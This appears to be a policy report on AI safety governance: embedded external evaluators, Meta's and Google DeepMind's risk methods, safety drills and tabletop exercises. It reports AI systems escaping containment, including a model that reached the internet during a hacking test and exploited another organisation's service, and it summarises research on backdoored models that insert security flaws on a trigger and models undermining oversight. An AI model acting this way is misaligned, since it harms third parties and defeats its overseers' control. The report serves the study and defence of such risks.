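Outside evaluators used to receive a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing this late could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, and it calls for evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees. Apollo, which tests models for deception, hoped to do this work itself, but its argument fits what happened at OpenAI, where the missed warnings came weeks before the break-in.

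In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have employee-like access. It compared them to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described a narrower arrangement. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work on an agreed subject. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The rules also cover conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and discussions with employees, a sensitive subject after Korbak's dismissal.

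Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying models during training, testing and internal use, under agreed limits on access. Apollo may explain those limits publicly, so readers of a reassuring report should be able to tell what its staff were not allowed to examine. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a shorter, six-week pilot. Its staff will work on site and review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, then report to the company and the public.

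NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. OpenAI presents the pilot as meeting its commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. A limited pilot could reasonably come before wider access, but six weeks is too short to see how a company behaves across several releases.

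Both companies still decide whether to train or release a model. The assessors' influence comes from what they can see and publish, so a request to delay publication could greatly weaken it if the company released the model in the meantime.

The OpenAI pilots are also mostly about models and tests. Apollo will ask whether training encourages models to undermine the controls on them, whether tests can reveal this, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Neither Apollo nor Transluce plans to ask whether a bad result would reach the chief executive, even though Apollo based its case for working inside companies partly on those companies' procedures. METR's staff at Anthropic are better placed to find out, because their employee-like access may let them see how colleagues handle a warning. But Anthropic granted that access voluntarily, whereas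 a bank cannot remove its examiners.

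## Working backwards from failure at Meta and Google DeepMind

Of the published company methods, Meta's threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests come closest to a reverse stress test. Like the OpenAI pilots, they mostly examine models rather than the company.

### From a break-in to a limit on a model

Most developers set their limits by capability. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes capability thresholds as the most common kind for biological risks and notes that they are easier to measure than risk itself. Meta (2025) instead starts from outcomes in its Frontier AI Framework, because the disasters worth preventing change less than models' capabilities do.

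The framework has six outcomes, three in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. The first cyber outcome leads to a limit on a model in five stages:

1. **Outcome.** An automated attack breaks into a large company's network and completes its aim, even though the company has installed every security update and follows best practice.
2. **Threat scenario.** The attacker wants to demand a ransom or steal the company's most important secrets. The model gets in, moves from machine to machine, finds the valuable data and copies it out. This takes little time, or costs far less than hiring criminals on the black market.
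3. **Enabling capability.** To do this, a model would need to solve complex "capture the flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. In these exercises, the player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. **Tests.** Meta first checks whether the model has the capability. If it doesn't, training continues. If it does, testers examine whether the model could carry out the scenario.
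5. **Rating.** A model that gives attackers significant help is "high" risk, and Meta will not release it until safeguards reduce the risk. A model is "critical" if it "uniquely enables" the scenario, meaning that the scenario would not happen without it, and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta then stops development.

The rule covers only models that "uniquely" enable an attack. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, an attacker could use either, so neither model meets that condition. This is partly reasonable, since withholding one model achieves little when criminals can use another. But if every developer applied the rule, none of them would have to stop.

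Meta also claimed that a model that cannot carry out the scenario cannot be used to cause the catastrophe. That is true only if every way of causing the catastrophe requires carrying out the scenario. An attacker could bribe an employee to get into the network and use the model only to find and copy the data. A model that can do only those two steps would fail a test of the whole attack but still be useful to the attacker.

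A model that passed the test might not stay at "critical" either. Meta would pause development and look for other barriers to the catastrophe. If it found one, it would add the barrier to the framework as a new scenario and test again, and the model could move down to "high". This is reasonable in principle, because breaking into a network is only part of causing a disaster. The danger is that Meta would be looking for new barriers just after an unwelcome result, with an expensive model on hold. The framework lets Meta decide when outside experts are needed.

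### What the entry tests keep out

An outcome has to pass four tests to get into the framework:

- **Plausible:** Meta can identify a causal route to it and simulate at least one scenario along that route.
- **Catastrophic:** the harm would be large, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody could already cause it, at that scale or cost, with existing tools.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people would feel the effects at once, or nobody could feasibly put them right.

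Other developers appear to use similar tests. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) includes among its reasons for treating some risks specially that they have a credible pathway to extreme harm and that their effects could be instantaneous or irreversible.

The fourth test excludes most slow harm. Suppose hospital staff rely on AI for so long that they can no longer spot its mistakes. They would lose only a little skill each year, and for a long time the hospital could reverse the loss by retraining them. Meta applied the test loosely to its own list, which includes widespread losses from long-running online scams. Those losses build up one victim at a time, and the police can sometimes recover the money.

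Neither the tests nor the method covers Meta's own governance. In 2025 Meta defined threat modelling as working out how "threat actors" could use a model to produce a catastrophe. That definition leaves out the manager at Calder who held back a bad score, because the manager was not trying to harm anyone. Calder's endpoint, a release above the company's limit, would also fail the second test because nobody had been hurt yet. Meta could run an exercise with its own staff in which a score is withheld, but the simulations in its framework are tests of models.

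### What Meta changed in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced the first version in April 2026. It kept the outcome-led method, the four entry tests and the six original outcomes, though it reworded several of them. The ratings changed more:

| Rating | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | The model uniquely enables a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
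| **High** | The model gives significant help towards a scenario. Do not release. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| **Moderate** | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

Removing the labels "stop" and "do not release" makes less practical difference than it appears to. The 2025 version already let Meta continue once it had adequate safeguards, and the 2026 version still forbids release without them. The more worrying change is that Meta can now go ahead with developing a critical model if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

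The new main standard, "substantially contribute", is stricter because it covers any model that is a material factor in a scenario, even if attackers have alternatives. Meta also changed the "net new" test to compare the outcome with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so a danger can count as new even if rivals' models already pose it. Meta's definition of an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a task, is inconsistent with this change because it still gives the comparison group access to existing AI models. If those models are already dangerous, the study could show little uplift from a new one that is just as dangerous.

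*Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the 2025 version, considered the bar for cyber outcomes very high. The new version lowers it in one respect. The target network now needs only the security typical of its kind, and testers also check whether the model can automate any single step that currently holds attackers back, which covers the case of the bribed employee. But the attack must now cause large-scale casualties or "significant financial loss", which Meta does not quantify.

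Meta also set a numerical limit, under which a model is no more than moderate risk if it solves fewer than 75% of simple hacking challenges in every category, with ten attempts at each. Allowing ten attempts makes the limit cautious. If a model has a 13% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or about 75%. Until harder tests are complete, Meta treats a model that reaches the limit as high risk and will not deploy it. Calder needed a rule like this because it released a model whose testers had run out of time. The high rating would be confirmed if, for example, the model completed an attack on a realistic company network without setting off an alarm.

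### The first models under the new rules

In June 2026, Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) applied the framework to a version of Muse Spark that reasons for longer. Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, posed a high risk from chemical and biological weapons. It checked that the safeguards for the original model still worked, lowered the rating to "moderate or lower" and released the model. A month later, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) reached the same result for a newer model, this time with possible high risk in cybersecurity as well.

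So the scenarios do affect what Meta does, at least by determining which safeguards a model needs. How much protection this gives depends on how well the safeguards have to work. For example, Meta's framework requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of requests in a test on biological weapons, but only 40% when testers use typical tricks to get round its refusals, so a model could pass while giving unsafe answers to 60% of requests that use these tricks. Meta says it may raise the threshold for more dangerous models, and Muse Spark Contemplating scored 95.4% on the test without tricks.

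In the June report, Meta also postponed the full assessment of one of the six outcomes, the development of new biological weapons by highly skilled groups, until a future deployment called for it. Meta thought the model might pose similar risks for this outcome. The delay is easier to defend because the published model was a chat service without tools for users. Still, a reader who saw only the overall rating might assume that Meta had fully assessed all six outcomes.

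### Loss of control as an endpoint

The largest addition in 2026 is a set of outcomes for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and have no feasible way to regain that ability. Meta argues that many routes to disaster pass through the same few failures, so it uses those failures as its endpoints instead of listing the disasters that might follow. The first is that Meta can no longer judge a model's safety before deployment, and the second is that it can no longer monitor what the model does in use.

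This is a good choice because many routes depend on it, the same reason Calder should change its release rule first. The endpoints also come early enough for the company to act.

One of Meta's scenarios comes close to a governance breakdown. In it, AI speeds up AI development until new capabilities appear faster than the organisation's evaluation processes can handle. Meta tests for this by measuring the model. It starts with software tasks that would take a person at least two hours, then checks whether the model can do a senior research engineer's work or whether AI progress has accelerated. None of these measurements would show whether Meta's testers are keeping up. To find that out, Meta would have to watch for a shrinking testing period, the early sign of Calder's late tests.

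Meta describes two further failures as "emerging" because it cannot yet measure them rigorously. People might gradually lose the ability to oversee AI as they come to depend on it, or a model might escape containment. The entry tests mostly exclude slow harms like the first, but Meta is at least studying it.

### Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes an alignment stress test as a search for a counterexample to a property that a safety argument depends on. The search includes the worst case, and a single counterexample means the argument has a weakness.

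Google DeepMind gives the example of a claim that models will be honest if developers train them on human feedback, meaning people's ratings of their answers. The claim doesn't specify where people will use the model, so it covers every situation, and testers can pick the one most likely to make the model lie.

The paper's case studies mostly come from other researchers. In one, Hubinger and colleagues tested the assumption that standard training can remove bad behaviour. They taught coding models to insert security flaws whenever the year in the prompt was 2024. The models still inserted the flaws after being trained to be helpful, honest and harmless. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the result shows that training can fail to remove it, but not how often a model would develop it by accident.

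*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent example from outside Google DeepMind. In alignment midtraining, developers train a model on many documents about how it should behave before training it on specific tasks. They hope the model will absorb principles and apply them in situations that the later training doesn't cover.

The researchers invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They gave the model documents about a charter of rules, then 8,192 training examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

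In conversation, though, both models knew the charter and endorsed it about equally often, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change. Baines and colleagues caution that they worked from public knowledge of the technique, which may differ from what the leading companies do.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* warns that a search that finds no counterexample gives no strong guarantee, because there may always be an attack that nobody has tried. In 2018, many papers at a machine learning conference used one family of techniques to defend image classifiers against images designed to fool them. Within months, Athalye and colleagues had completely broken six of seven such defences and partly broken the seventh.

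Google DeepMind suggests giving testers advantages that real attackers would lack, so that a clean result means more. For tests of misuse, it also recommends keeping the testers separate from the people who built the safeguards, so that the two groups are less likely to share blind spots. Testers' access also affects what they find. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked separate teams to find it. Several teams succeeded, but the one without access to the training data failed. An outside assessor with limited access could fail in the same way, and a company could mistake that failure for evidence that there is no problem.

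### How much of a reverse stress test is there?

The table compares the two methods with the five steps that banks follow.

| Step | Meta's 2026 framework | Google DeepMind's alignment stress test |
|---|---|---|
| **1. Fix the failure** | Present. Meta publishes the outcomes it wants to prevent. | Partial. The failure is a false assumption, with no stated harm to people or the company. |
| **2. List the routes** | Partial. Experts look for several routes, mostly through attackers or the model itself. | Partial. One counterexample is enough, so testers need not look for others. |
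| **3. Judge which routes are plausible** | Partial. Every outcome needs a plausible route, but Meta publishes no likelihoods and no figure for acceptable risk. | Missing. Testers look for the worst case, however unlikely. |
| **4. Find early signs and weak controls** | Partial. Enabling capabilities give early warning and testers attack the safeguards, but there is no test of how the company handles a warning. | Partial. Testers find weak technical controls but do not examine the people who run them. |
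| **5. Act on the findings** | Present. Meta must have working safeguards before it releases a high-risk model. | Partial. The results can inform a release decision, but no rule says what must follow. |

Meta's method is the closer of the two, partly because it is a company policy, whereas Google DeepMind describes its paper as a research agenda. Google DeepMind deliberately leaves governance out of the paper, though it calls governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work. The paper's stress tests could still form part of a fuller analysis. After the shipping experiment, for example, a developer could ask how 164 conflicting examples might get into its training data and who would notice them.

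Meta has less reason to leave its own organisation out of its scenarios. Its framework covers the company's decisions and names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk as the people who assign the risk rating, decide on deployment and confirm changes to the framework. They also receive reports of broken rules, as does an internal governance team. Their mistakes could therefore defeat several safeguards at once, yet none of the published scenarios includes such a mistake.

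An incident from August 2026 shows what analysing the organisation could add. According to the AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* page, one of Meta's models reportedly reached the internet during a hacking test because someone had misconfigured the test environment, then exploited a weakness in another organisation's real service. Meta was running the test with Irregular, an outside security company.

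The incident involved no attacker and apparently caused harm far short of catastrophic, so it doesn't fit any of Meta's main outcomes. A reverse stress test could start from a model under test reaching the internet. Analysts would ask who was supposed to check the environment and how quickly anyone would notice the traffic. With two companies running the test, they would also have to find out whether each had left the check to the other.

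## Company pledges to hold safety drills

A safety drill is a rehearsal of a developer's response to an AI emergency, either by discussion or by live action. A developer can use one to find out, before an incident, whether two companies have each left a safety check to the other. OpenAI planned yearly drills in December 2023 but made them a low priority in April 2025. Anthropic promised exercises in 2024. By October 2026, executives at both companies were reportedly preparing for the political reaction to a disaster, which is a different exercise from a safety drill.

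### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI promised to hold safety drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, known as the Beta. In the copy kept by AGORA, OpenAI wrote that it had to be ready for "fast-moving emergency scenarios". Staff would build "muscle memory" by practising some foreseeable emergencies and working out the right default response to each. The Safety Advisory Group, which advises OpenAI's leaders on severe risks, would call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year, and the Preparedness team would manage them.

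OpenAI added that being prepared included "how to stress-test against the pressures of our business or our culture". It had faced such pressure a month earlier, when its board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then took him back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

OpenAI's promise to rehearse a governance breakdown was unusually direct. The company accepted that its commercial interests and habits could lead it to make the wrong decision in an emergency. Meta's threat scenarios and Google DeepMind's alignment stress tests do not cover the companies' own leaders.

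The Beta also had a fast track for real emergencies. Normally the Preparedness team reported once a month, and the advisory group assessed any case for action. The group's chair then sent the case to OpenAI's leadership for a decision, with a copy to the board. If a severe risk developed quickly, for example because new evidence changed the company's view of a model's safety, the team could ask the group to handle its report urgently. The chair would also arrange an immediate response with the leadership. OpenAI set no time limit for any of this and did not specify what would happen if the leadership could not be reached, so a drill would have been an easy way to test how quickly the company could respond.

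An ordinary fire drill measures how quickly people leave a building. It doesn't test what happens when a manager tells them to stay and finish their work, unless the organisers arrange for a manager to do so. Similarly, a drill meant to test the effects of business pressure has to include that pressure.

At Calder, the invented developer, the organisers of a drill could report a score of 14, above the limit of 10, on the evening before a launch, when the press has been invited and the head of safety is on a flight. They would time how long the news took to reach someone who could halt the launch. They would also tell the chief executive that a delay would lose a large customer, and record the reply. If the deputy waited for the head of safety to land, the drill would have revealed a gap in Calder's rules without harming anyone.

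A good performance in a drill would be weak evidence that a company would respond well to a real incident, because people tend to behave better when they know it is a drill and no customer is about to leave. A bad performance is more informative, since a deputy who doesn't know during a drill whether deputies can halt a launch won't know during a real incident either.

OpenAI's promise was also weaker than it looks, because the yearly minimum was only a recommendation and the leadership made the decisions about drills, which the board could overrule. The chief executive could therefore turn down a drill meant to test their own behavior under pressure.

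OpenAI listed drills as an accountability measure, alongside outside audits and access for external researchers. Any audit trail from these measures was to be visible to the board and, with redactions, to employees, but OpenAI did not promise to publish the results of drills. It does not appear to have published the date, scenario or result of any drill, though drills may have taken place. The Beta was in force long enough for the yearly schedule to call for at least one.

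### Red teaming instead of drills

In April 2025 OpenAI released the second version of the framework. Its change log, on page 14, includes the item "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI explained that it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously red-teaming its safeguards and assessing how well they worked. The framework does not mention drills anywhere else, so the yearly schedule is gone, though OpenAI did not rule out holding a drill. The public announcement, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), lists six improvements without mentioning drills.

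OpenAI's reasoning has some merit. The company was releasing models more often, and a yearly exercise could not keep up with safeguards that changed every few weeks. But red teaming can only show that a filter fails, not whether anyone would delay a launch because of that failure. The Beta's words about business and culture addressed that second part of the problem.

The second version does include ways to test some of the people involved. Its examples of evidence for a safeguard include the response times of human monitoring teams, the time taken to fix a known jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's refusals), and a study of whether people who receive a monitor's alert understand it and act before significant harm occurs. These are illustrations rather than commitments, and they cover staff who handle alerts but not executives. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI wrote that safeguards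 for stronger models would require "a new level of planning and coordination across the company", which seems to be a reason to hold drills.

Under the Beta, the board automatically received the advisory group's cases and other documentation. In the second version, OpenAI no longer promises to send every case automatically, a smaller change that also matters in an emergency.

The second version kept the fast track almost unchanged, but it says only that "we" can request it, whereas the Beta named the Preparedness team. This may have mattered little while one team did most of the work. But Constantin described a reorganisation in 2026 that put different leaders in charge of different risks, so an employee with urgent evidence might now be unsure who should make the request. A short discussion exercise would reveal any such confusion.

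The Hugging Face incident shows why it helps to test both the staff who handle alerts and the executives above them. A study of how people respond to alerts might have caught the on-call staff's mistake in June 2026, and a company-wide drill might have revealed that warnings were not reaching senior leaders. Nobody can know whether a drill that spring would have helped, since the organisers might have chosen a different scenario, such as a stolen model or a pathogen, although staff would have had to pass a warning upwards in those scenarios too.

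OpenAI's response has relied heavily on better monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes classifiers that check a model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). They are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and they add about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI now requires them during reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its most capable models.

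Such monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Red teamers can attack a monitor for months without discovering that it isn't running on a particular model. A drill could start from that situation to find out who would notice.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, saying that most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer suited its systems. OpenAI was still using the existing version in September. It could use the rewrite to bring the drills back. If it does, the board's safety committee should call for them, so that the leaders being tested cannot refuse.

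### Anthropic's exercises

In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic pledged to develop procedures for incident scenarios and to run exercises to make sure it was ready for them. Its examples were pausing training after a model reached a dangerous capability, responding to a security incident involving a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and dealing with a severe jailbreak in a model already in use, possibly by restricting customers' access.

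Anthropic set no timetable for the exercises and did not mention business pressure. But a training pause is expensive, so a realistic rehearsal of one would involve that pressure anyway. The rehearsal would also require a decision from senior people, whereas engineers could do most of the work in a jailbreak rehearsal.

Anthropic later softened its policy on pauses to stay competitive, Axios (2026) reported in February 2026. The company had previously paused development of potentially dangerous models, according to Axios, but would no longer do so if a competitor had released a comparable or better model.

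If Anthropic still rehearses a pause, the exercise now has to include deciding whether a rival's model is comparable, perhaps from a few days of public test scores, while the training run continues. Executives who would rather carry on can reasonably argue that it is, and those who want to stop have to show that the rival model is worse. A useful exercise would give participants mixed evidence. For example, the rival model might match Anthropic's at programming but be much less capable in biology, the area that caused the alarm. If the participants could not agree on whether the models were comparable, Anthropic would learn before a real case arose that its rule needed a clearer definition.

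### Planning for "the day after"

The Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October 2026 that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after a catastrophe. They expected a large-scale event, most likely a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they thought a major event would happen within six to 12 months.

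The planning included red-teaming for worst cases, but Curi found that it focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI. Company executives thought regulation had no chance of passing at the time, but they wanted to influence the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

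OpenAI told Axios that it holds "preparedness exercises where teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios" and that it does not treat these scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that many leading AI researchers and executives consider a major incident inevitable.

OpenAI's statement suggests that it still holds something like the drills it made a low priority in 2025, at least as discussions. But the statement leaves out when the exercises took place, whether executives took part and whether the company changed anything afterwards. The Axios article is also weak evidence of what the companies neglect. It is a political story based largely on unnamed sources, and a company might well rehearse its technical response without mentioning it to a policy reporter.

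Companies can reasonably prepare for the politics of a disaster, because legislators may have to act within days on a subject that few of them know well, and they will need technical help. But the companies have a large financial interest in what Congress does, and one of them may have caused the disaster.

### Three rehearsals of the same attack

A company that has rehearsed the politics may still be unable to contain a model or decide to switch it off. Imagine that card payments fail across several American states, and early evidence suggests that the attackers used Calder's newest model. Calder could have prepared for that day in any of these ways:

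| Rehearsal | Who takes part | What they practise | What a bad result looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Political fallout** | Executives, lobbyists and press officers | Explaining the attack to Congress and the public | Calder denies involvement, then has to correct itself |
| **Technical containment** | Engineers and security staff | Finding the attackers' accounts, cutting off access and looking for copies of the model | The attackers return through an account that nobody found |
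| **Decision to halt** | The chief executive, the head of safety and the board | Choosing whether to withdraw the model from every customer before the evidence is complete | Six hours pass while each person waits for someone else to decide |

Political planning is the easiest of these for a company to justify because it protects the company's own interests. A decision to halt is the hardest to rehearse honestly because the participants have the most to lose from a poor result and may also control whether the exercise takes place.

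Containment can be difficult even for a well-prepared company. Curi reports that in a recent campaign against South Korean financial organisations, one hacker allegedly used AI tools built on Chinese models, including DeepSeek, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. The hacker then asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for help finding places to sell the data. Anthropic could have closed the account, but the data had already been stolen. An exercise based on this case would have to involve more than one company and account for open-weight models, which anyone can download and their developers cannot recall.

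Some of the technical response may soon be automatic. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* that OpenAI is working on a way to shut AI systems down without waiting for a person. Members of both parties in Congress also support a compulsory "kill switch" for advanced AI, though experts have questioned whether turning off every system is feasible.

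Automating a shutdown would save time in an attack, but people still have to decide beforehand what should trigger it. If a false alarm cut off a hospital or a large customer, managers would be under pressure to make the trigger less sensitive, and after several changes it might not respond to a real attack. A drill can test for this by sending the system a realistic warning at the trigger's current threshold. The drill should also test whether anyone can override the shutdown, and whether the board would hear about it.

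In August 2026, OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning aimed at deployment and put its largest training run on hold. These decisions are better evidence of its willingness to stop than a drill could provide. But OpenAI made them after the break-in and with time to consider them, so they are weak evidence of what it would do in the first hour of an attack.

Executives already set aside time for the political scenarios, so a company could add the other two rehearsals to the same session. The organisers could require the chief executive to decide whether to withdraw the model before anyone discusses what to tell Congress.

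## Tabletop exercises and crisis simulations for AI incidents

A tabletop exercise, in which the people responsible talk through their response to an invented incident, is the cheapest way to rehearse withdrawing a model. It needs a meeting room, a facilitator and an hour or two. *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND, a research organisation, has run hundreds of AI crisis simulations. Officials in the United States and Canada have taken part in others. Most of the published results concern what governments would do, so a developer that wants to test its own procedures has to adapt the format.

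### Building an exercise

The organisers first need an objective that the players could fail to meet, such as deciding within an hour whether to withdraw a model, rather than a general aim like "raising awareness of AI risk". The objective then determines who should take part. CoSN's *Facilitating a Tabletop Incident Response Exercise* (2025), a guide from an American association for school technology staff, makes choosing the participants the facilitator's first task and recommends broad representation.

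The facilitator reads out an opening scenario, then adds "injects", new information that forces the players to make another decision. In HAIWIRE, an open-source game about AI incidents, players draw the scenario and the injects at random. Its makers work at IQT, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In an example from *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024), a company's chess-playing robot breaks its seven-year-old opponent's finger. The players say what they would do, then draw an inject in which employees are furious because most of them heard about the accident online or from outsiders, and nobody has told them what the company is doing about it.

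A small group can finish a game of HAIWIRE in about 20 minutes. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute sessions, including one in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool that people are using to judge whether a politically explosive video is genuine. Random injects make HAIWIRE quick to set up, but they may not test the weakness that most worries the developer. A developer with a specific objective should write its own injects.

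During the discussion, someone who isn't playing should write down each decision, who made it, when, and what that person knew at the time. Without a record, the players will probably remember the exercise as more orderly than it was. The review afterwards should compare the record with the exercise's objective. Each resulting fix needs an owner, a deadline and a test in the next exercise.

### Discussion exercises and live drills

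A tabletop exercise can show that people know what to do, but it takes a live drill to find out whether they can do it. In a discussion, an engineer can say that switching off the model would take ten minutes, and the facilitator has little way to check. In a live drill, the engineer has to switch it off. The company might discover that one server is still running the model, or that the tool for moving customers to an older version needs a password that only two people have.

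Withdrawing a model from every customer as a test would be expensive, and dangerous if a hospital depended on it. A developer could start with an internal copy, then withdraw the model from 1% of its customers at a quiet hour, after warning them. It would measure how long the last server took to stop answering and how long restoring service took. A successful small drill would still leave some doubt, because the developer might have enough computing power to move 1% of its customers to an older model but not all of them.

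It makes sense to hold the discussion first. If nobody knows who can order a withdrawal, the company can find that out without disturbing customers. Brennen also recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks and someone has to decide what to do with the system in the meantime. A live drill is a good way to test the plan.

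### A sample exercise for a developer

The exercise tests whether Calder, the invented developer, can decide within an hour to withdraw its newest model when the evidence is incomplete. The players are the chief executive, the head of safety, the engineer on call, a lawyer, a press officer and the manager responsible for large customers. A facilitator from outside the safety team runs it, and an internal auditor takes notes. The exercise lasts 90 minutes, including 30 for the review.

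The facilitator begins: "It is 9 a.m. on Tuesday. A water company says that an AI agent running on our model has changed the passwords for its pumps. The pumps are working, but staff can't log in." Nobody knows whether an attacker was involved, which is realistic. IQT's 2021 analysis of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, cited by Brennen, found that 95% did not involve an attacker.

| Minute | Inject | Decision | What the auditor watches for |
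|---|---|---|---|
| **10** | A hospital reports the same problem. Engineers suspect a common cause but need six hours to confirm it. | Withdraw the model, restrict it or wait | Whether the players agree on who has the authority to decide |
| **25** | A monitoring analyst says she reported this behaviour nine days ago, and her manager closed the report as a duplicate. The draft press statement says Calder had no warning. | Whether to change the statement and tell the board | Whether anyone asks what other reports the manager closed |
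| **40** | The cloud company that hosts half of Calder's service will withdraw a model only if a named contact asks. That person left Calder in March. | How to stop the model on those servers | How long the players take to find another route |

The second inject is the governance breakdown, which gives the players a reason to protect a colleague and the company just when they need to know what the analyst saw. The facilitator should use an invented manager, because a real one would spend the exercise defending their team. The lawyer has to work out whether a legal deadline for reporting the incident has started and, if so, whether it started on Tuesday or nine days earlier.

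If the players agree to withdraw the model at minute 52 but leave the press statement unchanged, they have met the objective, and the review still produces three fixes. Calder will give each cloud company two contacts and check the list every three months. A second person must approve closing any monitoring report as a duplicate. The press officer will ask the monitoring team before saying that the company had no warning.

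With another half hour, the group could work backwards from the closed report, asking why it looked like a duplicate and how many reports the manager reads in a day. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes a similar step, called backcasting, in some of RAND's exercises. The players discuss what people could have done beforehand to prevent the crisis or reduce the damage. This adds a short reverse stress test to an exercise that otherwise runs forward.

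### Exercises with governments and companies

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise takes two hours, and players don't need to prepare. Ten to 16 people play the US president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are now taking over factories.

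RAND ran the scenario four times in 2025. The players' responses depended heavily on whether they blamed China or a rogue AI. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had launched the attack, but they wanted its help to lock down networks quickly if a rogue AI was responsible. They thought it would be very hard to do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

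The players also wanted to shut down particular machines rather than everything, but doubted the government could. Many pointed out that most people with the skills to analyse a rogue model work for private companies. A developer could therefore expect urgent calls from officials in such a crisis, even if its model was not involved, and could add one to its own exercise.

Only a minority of the players RAND recruited were very experienced. Of the 50 people in the four runs, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND or elsewhere.

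Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in one year. The scenarios include Two Moonshots, which RAND had run six times when *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reported on it. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario in which an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic while several countries and groups race to make similar weapons. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. One of the main questions, and a very important one for developers, was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

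The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has tested cooperation with companies more directly. In 2024, it brought more than 50 experts from government and industry to a Microsoft site in Virginia for the federal government's first exercise with the private sector on AI security incidents. They spent four hours working through a cyber incident involving an AI system, including what information to share and with whom. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the agency used the exercises to develop a playbook for cooperation, and tested a draft with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators at the second one. This is a good sequence for a developer to copy, because the second exercise can test the plan developed from the first.

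In Canada, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) held a full-day exercise in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister. Players came from government, academia and business. CIGI's report on the exercise, *AI National Security Scenarios*, calls its findings preliminary but urges governments to start assessing the most challenging scenarios immediately.

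### Games about a race to advanced AI

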